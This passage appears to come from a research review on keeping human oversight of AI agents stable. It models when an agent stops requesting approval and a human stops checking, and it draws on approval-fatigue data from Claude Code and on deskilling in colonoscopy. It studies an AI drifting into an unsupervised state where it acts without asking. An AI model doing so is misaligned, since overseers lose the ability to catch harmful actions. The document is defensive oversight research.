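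Without a penalty, the model has no stable safe state. In one of its examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and the good news source costs her 0.05. Developers earn 0.4 from each adoption, and safety costs them half that amount. These payoffs imply that paying for news beats blind adoption only while fewer than 88% of developers are safe, and that safety is worthwhile for developers only while more than 62.5% of users follow the good source. When enough developers are safe, users therefore stop paying for news, which removes the developers' incentive to be safe. The populations cycle, as in the inspection game.

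The cycle can also collapse, because a state with no adoption and no safe products is always an attractor. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried nearly 1.2 million starting states, and 38.6% ended there. In the example above, the population kept cycling when half its developers started out safe but collapsed when 45% did. Finite populations again did better. In them, random experimentation consistently restored high cooperation, even when every user and developer started out uncooperative.

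In the oversight game, unlike in the other two models, an AI system that asks still makes risky proposals, so each check prevents a loss of L and checking can be part of an attractor. But if the AI system also learns to propose only safe actions, L shrinks and the supervisor is like a user with a safe developer, for whom checking takes effort without finding any problems.

### Approvals and interruptions in practice

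*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether people refuse a harmful one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

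To refuse, a tester had to read the request and recognise the danger, so the experiment measured the product of y and q. In the oversight game, the AI's gain from asking becomes Lyq − c_a, which depends on the same product. At a cost ratio of r = 0.1, asking is worthwhile only if yq exceeds 10%. The overall refusal rate of 13.6% is just above that threshold, but the rate late in a session is only half of it.

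Real users may do better or worse than the testers did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own code and had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support a change to its product. Even so, the fall within sessions is consistent with repeated approval becoming a habit. The habit seems to depend on the kind of request. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, although this may be because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

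Many users have also stopped receiving some approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who run Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. That check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Claude Code returns to manual approval only if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users will therefore get less practice at judging individual commands, and the commands they still judge are likely to come from difficult sessions.

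People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, however, rather than approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between user messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

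Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, a falling approval rate overstates the decline in oversight. This switch would also remove the unsupervised equilibrium, because users who can stop the agent without being prompted have a reason to keep watching even if the agent never requests approval.

The evidence for this reading is suggestive at best. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and Claude Code's default settings push new users towards manual approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Most interruptions are not about safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study measured how often people interrupted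 but did not test whether they did so when it mattered.

In the same study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Across a broader sample of Anthropic's customers, however, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions and only 67% of the most complex. The last two figures are upper estimates, because the language model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

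### Attention and skill in medicine

Medicine has a longer record of people working with automated advice. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to watch a system less closely because it has been reliable, and *automation bias* is the tendency to follow its advice even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. Readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer, and training in AI literacy did not stop physicians from being misled by bad advice. Sánchez rates this evidence as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

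People don't always defer to a machine, either. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians did not simply adopt its answers. An overseer like this might stay independent but supervise poorly, because she would also overrule the system when it was right.

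The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it (795) and the three months after (648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

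Zhou warns that the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study adjusted for known differences such as age and sex, but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI assistance, while they had it and after it was withdrawn. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

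| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times as high with AI as before it was introduced, but only 1.03 times as high after it was removed. They had neither gained nor lost skill from using it. For the experienced doctors, the odds after removal were 0.93 times those before AI was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

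The two results are less contradictory than they look. The Polish study estimated a ratio of 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), so both results are compatible with a modest loss for experienced doctors, with a ratio of about 0.8. The Polish doctors also switched between days with and without AI, and may have relaxed on the days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost access to it permanently. Finally, the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, the size range where an earlier trial reviewed by Sánchez found much of the benefit of AI assistance.

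Even the Polish estimate describes a small drop compared with that of the coding testers, whose refusal rate fell by more than two thirds within a single session. If an overseer's catch rate fell in the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, her effective cost ratio r/q would rise by about 27%, for example from 0.2 to 0.25. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but so far the evidence that overseers stop paying attention is stronger than the evidence that they forget how to judge.

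### When the overseer is replaced

None of these studies follows an AI system as one overseer hands it over to another. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of newcomers with experienced people, which show how their habits differ but not how an established arrangement responds when the overseer changes.

On Anthropic's figures, replacing an experienced Claude Code user with a new one would bring back many manual approvals and cut interruptions by almost half. It isn't clear which change matters more. Fresh attention should help, since the testers refused dangerous commands most often at the start of a session. But a newcomer may not yet know what the agent tends to get wrong, and so may not know when to stop it.

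Unlike a new user, who begins with the product's default settings, a successor may inherit rules that already let most commands through. Then y starts low even if she is naturally careful, because the agent never shows her the requests. If the agent also learned to ask less under her predecessor, the pair may begin near play/trust, as when a new overseer and a retrained system arrive in the same week.

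In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the outcome depends heavily on how skilled a new hire already is. With an AI skill of 0.5, a newcomer who delegates 10% of her tasks reaches full skill if she starts at 0.5 but loses her skill if she starts at 0.2. The colonoscopy evidence on beginners is more encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors kept their skill, and *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among trainees who had learned with AI assistance. But that study covered only six doctors, and all these beginners were still examining patients themselves. An overseer who has only ever approved an AI system's work would have had much less practice.

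## How can a deference equilibrium be made easier to reach and harder to leave?

A company can shape what its next overseer and the AI system learn, though it can't choose how much practice the overseer starts with. It does this by setting the training rewards, the AI's update rule, and the timing of releases and staff changes. Each of these choices can widen the basin of attraction around deference, and most can also widen the basin around a bad arrangement.

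### Payoffs that point the same way

Overman and Bayati begin with the payoffs. They analyse the oversight game as a *Markov potential game*. In a Markov game, the players' choices at each step affect which situation comes next. It is also a potential game if one function, Φ, tracks everyone's incentives: when one player alone changes policy, that player's expected total reward changes by the same amount as Φ. Each player's value then splits into two parts:

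V_AI = Φ + U_AI

V_H = Φ + U_H

Φ depends on both policies, U_AI only on the human's policy, and U_H only on the AI's. If the players share one reward, both U terms are zero and Φ is the shared value.

Under Overman and Bayati's *local alignment theorem*, if an AI benefits from switching from ask to play in one situation while the human's policy stays the same, the switch cannot lower the human's value. The AI's gain equals the change in Φ, and the human's value changes by that amount plus the change in U_H. The theorem therefore assumes that U_H does not fall when the AI stops asking, which Overman and Bayati call the *ask-burden assumption*. This rules out cases where being asked gives the human a benefit that Φ leaves out.

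A shared reward always satisfies the assumption, but a private cost of asking can violate it. In the smart-lock case, where L is 32 and a request costs 3, suppose the human checks 5% of the time. If the AI stops asking, the expected loss rises by 1.6 and the cost of the request disappears. Both players gain 1.4 if they both bear that cost, but if only the AI bears it, the AI gains 1.4 and the human loses 1.6. Who bears the cost therefore affects whether the theorem's protection for the human applies, but not which corners are equilibria. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing quickly creates such a private cost.

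Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the AI can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava in their gridworld, so it offers little protection in long tasks.

The theorem also allows a switch that benefits both players to leave them at an equilibrium worse than deference, even when they share every payoff. In the smart-lock case, both players receive −35 at ask/trust. If the AI switches from ask to play, both payoffs rise to −32, as the theorem requires, but the pair is then at the unsupervised equilibrium, 26 points below deference. Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a sequence of such switches, but they hold the human's policy fixed throughout.

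Overman and Bayati's second main result concerns a *safe minimum-oversight equilibrium*. A pair of policies is safe if it never leads to an unsafe action from the given starting state. Among the safe pairs, they choose one with the lowest expected cost of asking and checking, so neither player can reduce that cost alone without making the pair unsafe. In the one-state game, ask/oversee is the only safe pair, so it would qualify even if L were 2 and both costs were 3, when either player would gain by switching to another strategy.

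A large enough penalty can make safety the best policy without this restriction. Suppose every unsafe pair of policies causes a violation with probability at least η. Then every pair with the highest shared value is safe if the penalty exceeds (c_a + c_h)/((1 − γ)η). With the gridworld's costs of 0.1 each and a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold is 20/η, so the gridworld's penalty of 50 exceeds it only if every unsafe pair causes a violation more than 40% of the time. An AI that skips one request in a hundred would usually cause violations far less often than that.

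Even when the condition holds, it applies only to the highest peak of Φ. Independent learners climb Φ from wherever they start, so they can end up at play/trust, which is a lower peak. Increasing the penalty shrinks that peak's basin but never removes the peak.

Giving the AI a private bonus for asking would do more. If the bonus exceeds c_a, asking is worthwhile even when nobody checks, so play/trust stops being an equilibrium and the human starts checking once requests are common. But the AI would also earn the bonus by asking about harmless actions. To prevent that, the developer would have to identify the risky steps in advance, and could then require a request at each of them instead of offering a bonus.

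### Two experiments with a shared reward

In the gridworld, the players learned to avoid the lava completely, and their rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The drop matters because a pair that stopped at every step would also avoid the lava.

Overman and Bayati repeated the experiment, this time subtracting 0.05 from the AI's own payoff for each request and 0.5 from the human's own payoff for each check. The players still learned to avoid every violation. The AI asked at about 40% of steps and the human checked at about 32%, so at least 8% of steps involved a request that the human didn't check.

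The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. Each copy had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3, so indiscriminate caution scored poorly. Over the whole smart-lock task, asking and overseeing at every step yields about −18, while doing so only at the two risky steps yields about +21.

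The pairs trained on 114 scenarios and faced the other 30 as a test. Over ten runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. The final rates were:

| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

This is good evidence that two learners can coordinate without communicating, but weaker evidence that they can acquire deference from a bad start. At risky steps, both rates were already around 85% when training began, probably in part because the models were prompted to ask or oversee when an action was risky. The mildest hazards carried a 70% chance of a penalty of 18, which gives a cost ratio of about 0.24, so both rates started far above the threshold. Most of the change was at safe steps, where both rates fell from 40–50% to below 10%. No person took part, so the experiment also leaves out fatigue and loss of skill.

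None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, disturbed a pair after it had settled. The private costs, for instance, applied from the start of training. But the two-adapter design would make it easy to test a later disturbance. A researcher could replace the trained "human" adapter with one trained to trust at risky steps, resume training and see whether deference returned. Replacing both adapters at once would test the combined disturbance of a retrained system and a new overseer.

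### Learning that takes the partner into account

Ordinary policy gradient treats a partner's behaviour as fixed during each update. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested a method on the Stag Hunt that adds one correction for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning and another for how it affects its partner's.

The proven result concerns a *certified attraction region*, a ball around the target equilibrium within which ordinary policy gradient is guaranteed to move the players towards it. Let μ be the strength of that pull, λ the weight on the correction, and μ_M the inward pull that the correction adds near the target. If μ_M is positive and λ is small, the guaranteed radius grows in proportion to μ + λμ_M. The result doesn't apply if the correction points away from the target.

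In 100 paired runs of each game, the correction for the partner's learning accounted for nearly all the improvement:

| Learning rule | Cooperation in the Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With the correction for own learning | 27% | 8% |
| With the correction for the partner's learning | 42% | 32% |
| With both corrections | 42% | 37% |

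Shcherbinin and colleagues checked whether the first correction pointed towards cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but did not measure μ_M. They found an average cosine of 0.83, where 1 would mean pointing directly at cooperation. Of the 441 starting points on their grid, 72 switched to cooperation and none switched away from it.

The correction usually doesn't vanish at the equilibrium, so leaving it on can shift the point where the players settle. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose fading it out once the players have entered the right basin. In the Stag Hunt, fading it out made no clear difference, with 42.5% of runs reaching cooperation against 41.25% with a constant correction. In the cooking game with neural networks, where the researchers switched the correction off at a fixed time, none of 25 runs learned to cooperate. The guarantee is lost if the players haven't entered the basin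 by the time the correction is switched off.

In the one-state oversight game, the effect of this method depends on who bears the costs. If the AI uses the correction and the human follows ordinary gradient ascent with step size η, each extra unit of asking raises her checking by ηL at the next update. When each player bears only its own cost, her checking is worth Lx to the AI, which is never negative, so the correction always favours asking. With L = 1, costs of 0.1 and η = 0.5, the crossing point falls from a checking rate of 10% to 5%.

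If the players share the costs, the human's checking is worth only Lx − c_h to the AI, which is negative while the AI asks less than 10% of the time. The correction then discourages the AI from asking when it already rarely asks. Shared costs satisfy the conditions of the local alignment theorem, but they make this method useless for moving a pair near play/trust away from it.

The designer also has to choose a target equilibrium, and the one with the highest payoff may not be the fairest or the most robust. The method works for any target that meets the condition, including one in which nobody checks.

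### Learning the right lesson from a correction

An overseer's corrections are of limited use if the system learns the wrong thing from them. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in robots that update their estimate of a person's preferences after each physical push. Their basin of attraction is the set of human actions that lead the robot to update its estimate towards the person's true preferences, rather than a set of starting habits.

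Let e be the gap between the true preferences and the estimate, g the direction and size of the update, and α the learning rate. The gap shrinks if

α‖g‖² < 2e·g

If an estimate of a single preference is off by 1, any step of less than 2 in the right direction brings it closer. If a person pushes too hard and causes a step of 2.5, the estimate ends up off by 1.5 on the other side.

Mehta and colleagues train a neural network in advance to add a correction to g, so that more human actions satisfy this condition. The training requires a guess about which preferences are likely and how people make mistakes. In a study where 12 participants taught a robot arm to carry a cup, the method reduced the time they spent on corrections and the errors in the robot's final behaviour, compared with two earlier methods. In simulations where people's preferences came from an unexpected distribution, it did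 no better than simpler rules.

If the correction is too strong, it can also make the robot too stable, so that the robot settles on one of the expected preferences whatever the person tries to teach it. Mehta and colleagues limit the correction to the size of the original update, so it can cancel what the robot would have learned from a push but not reverse it. The same risk would arise for an AI system that "corrects" unusual instructions from its overseer towards what most overseers want.

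### Minimum rates and planted tests

A company can also set a minimum rate for either the human's checking or the AI's asking. If the human checks at least 20% of the time and r = 0.1, asking is worthwhile for the AI from any starting point. Once the AI asks more than 10% of the time, checking becomes worthwhile for the human too, and the pair moves to deference. Requiring the AI to ask about a random 20% of its risky actions has the same effect. In the model, either rule alone removes the unsupervised equilibrium.

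The minimum checking rate needs some margin above r. With L = 1, costs of 0.1 and an AI that starts by asking 1% of the time, asking takes about 120 units of time to reach 10% if the minimum is 12%, and 24 if it is 20%. While the AI isn't asking, checking at the 20% minimum costs 0.02 per decision, which is small compared with a loss of 1.

Random exploration in training creates a minimum of this kind, but it can be too low. In Overman and Bayati's tool-use runs, each model chose at random 10% of the time. If those random choices were split evenly between its two options, it asked or oversaw at least 5% of the time, a minimum below the scenarios' cost ratios of about 6% to 24%. In Bashir and colleagues' simulations, frequent random choices helped to sustain safe development, which supports the general idea but not its application to people who review requests.

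People may also click through a compulsory check without thinking. The minimum therefore has to apply to yq, the share of harmful requests that the overseer catches, which was only about 5% late in the sessions of Anthropic's testers. A company can measure yq only on requests it knows are harmful, such as test cases it has planted.

Planted cases can also make checking worthwhile when real harms are rare. In the earlier example of drift, staying ready to refuse lowered the supervisor's payoff by 0.05 per decision. If each planted case she catches adds 10 to her payoff, one case in every 200 requests is enough to offset this. Planted cases can also remove the unsupervised equilibrium, because they reach her whether or not the AI asks. If 2% of decisions include a planted case and each catch adds 6, checking adds 0.12 per decision to her payoff and subtracts only 0.1.

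These figures depend on planted cases looking like real ones. If she learns to recognise the planted cases, she may stay alert only to them. A generous reward for catches may also lead her to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's experiment measured vigilance but did not test whether repeated planting improves it.

Both measures can also preserve oversight that is no longer worthwhile. With L at 5 and both costs at 3, a minimum rate above 60% would keep the pair at deference, for a payoff of −6 instead of −5. Planted tests could similarly keep a supervisor checking a system whose real errors have become too rare to justify the checks.

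### Staggered changes and limits on drift

In the model, the human-AI pair recovers from a new release or a change of overseer alone, but not from both together. This is the argument for making the two changes at different times. Doing so requires the company to keep the old system or the old overseer in place for longer, which may do harm if the old system has a known fault.

Gradual staff turnover preserves bad habits as well as good ones. Suppose 15 supervisors each check 1% of the time, the AI asks 1% of the time and r = 0.1. Replacing one of them with a supervisor who checks 95% of the time raises the average only to about 7%, which is still below the threshold. She will probably learn to stop checking before a second careful recruit arrives. Replacing all 15 at once with equally careful recruits would bring the pair to deference. A company should therefore stagger staff changes when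 oversight works and consider changing many people together when it doesn't.

Developers can also penalise an AI system for moving away from a reference policy during training. Suppose the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy that asks with log-odds X₀. Under replicator dynamics, the log-odds of asking then follow:

dX/dt = Ly − c_a − β(X − X₀)

With L = 1, c_a = 0.1, β = 0.05 and a reference policy that asks 95% of the time, the AI asks 72% of the time even if the human never checks. The human soon finds checking worthwhile again, so the unsupervised equilibrium disappears.

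If the reference policy is to ask only 5% of the time, the same penalty makes deference harder to reach, because it raises the crossing point from a checking rate of 10% to about 14%. If β is 2, the AI asks less than 8% of the time even when the human checks everything, so checking stops being worthwhile and deference can't last.

The reference also has to stay the same across releases. If developers instead measure drift from the latest version each time, and nobody checks in the meantime, the rate of asking falls from 95% to 72%, then to 26%, and to under 5% by the third release.

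Plaut's agents trained with a penalty of this type and kept most of their safety gain. This is some evidence for the penalty, although how much it contributed is unknown. The penalty may also slow the learning of useful skills, because it applies to all changes in behaviour, not only to changes in asking.

### Slower growth of reliance

An overseer can also protect her judgement by changing how quickly she comes to rely on the AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model of skill and delegation, slower adjustment helps people who are less skilled than the AI but harms those who are more skilled. Less skilled people are learning to delegate more, so a delay gives them time to practise, whereas more skilled people are learning to delegate less, so a delay prolongs their loss of practice.

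In the limit of very slow adjustment, with an AI skill of 0.5 and the earlier rate of forgetting, the threshold for losing skill is one third of tasks for everyone. At the default speed, it was 7% for someone who starts with a skill of 0.2 and 62% for someone who starts with 0.8. Slow adjustment therefore lets the beginner delegate more before losing skill, but the expert less.

A better rule is to increase reliance slowly and reduce it quickly. Huang and Vishnoi find that the high-skill basin grows when people respond more strongly to evidence that their own work is better than the AI's. In their equations, this change helps only people who start out more skilled than the AI, and slower increases in reliance help only those who start out less skilled, so the two changes can be combined without conflict.

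Another option is to add a penalty λ to each delegated task, for example through extra steps that discourage unnecessary delegation. This affects delegation in the same way as making the AI system less skilful. The work of a system with a skill of 0.8 has a shortfall of 0.04. A λ of 0.21 raises the apparent shortfall to 0.25, the value for a system with a skill of 0.5. A person with a skill of 0.5 can then start by delegating up to 33% of her tasks, rather than 3%, without ending up at the low-skill attractor.

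Huang and Vishnoi also consider a penalty for detected AI output, which is weaker because even certain detection raises the apparent shortfall only to 0.20. Their paper has no human data supporting any of these interventions. Reducing reliance faster improves performance immediately, because it applies when the person's own work is better than the AI's. The other interventions reduce immediate performance whenever they limit delegation to a system that does better work. For example, the λ of 0.21 cancels the entire advantage of the AI's work over that of a person with a skill of 0.5.
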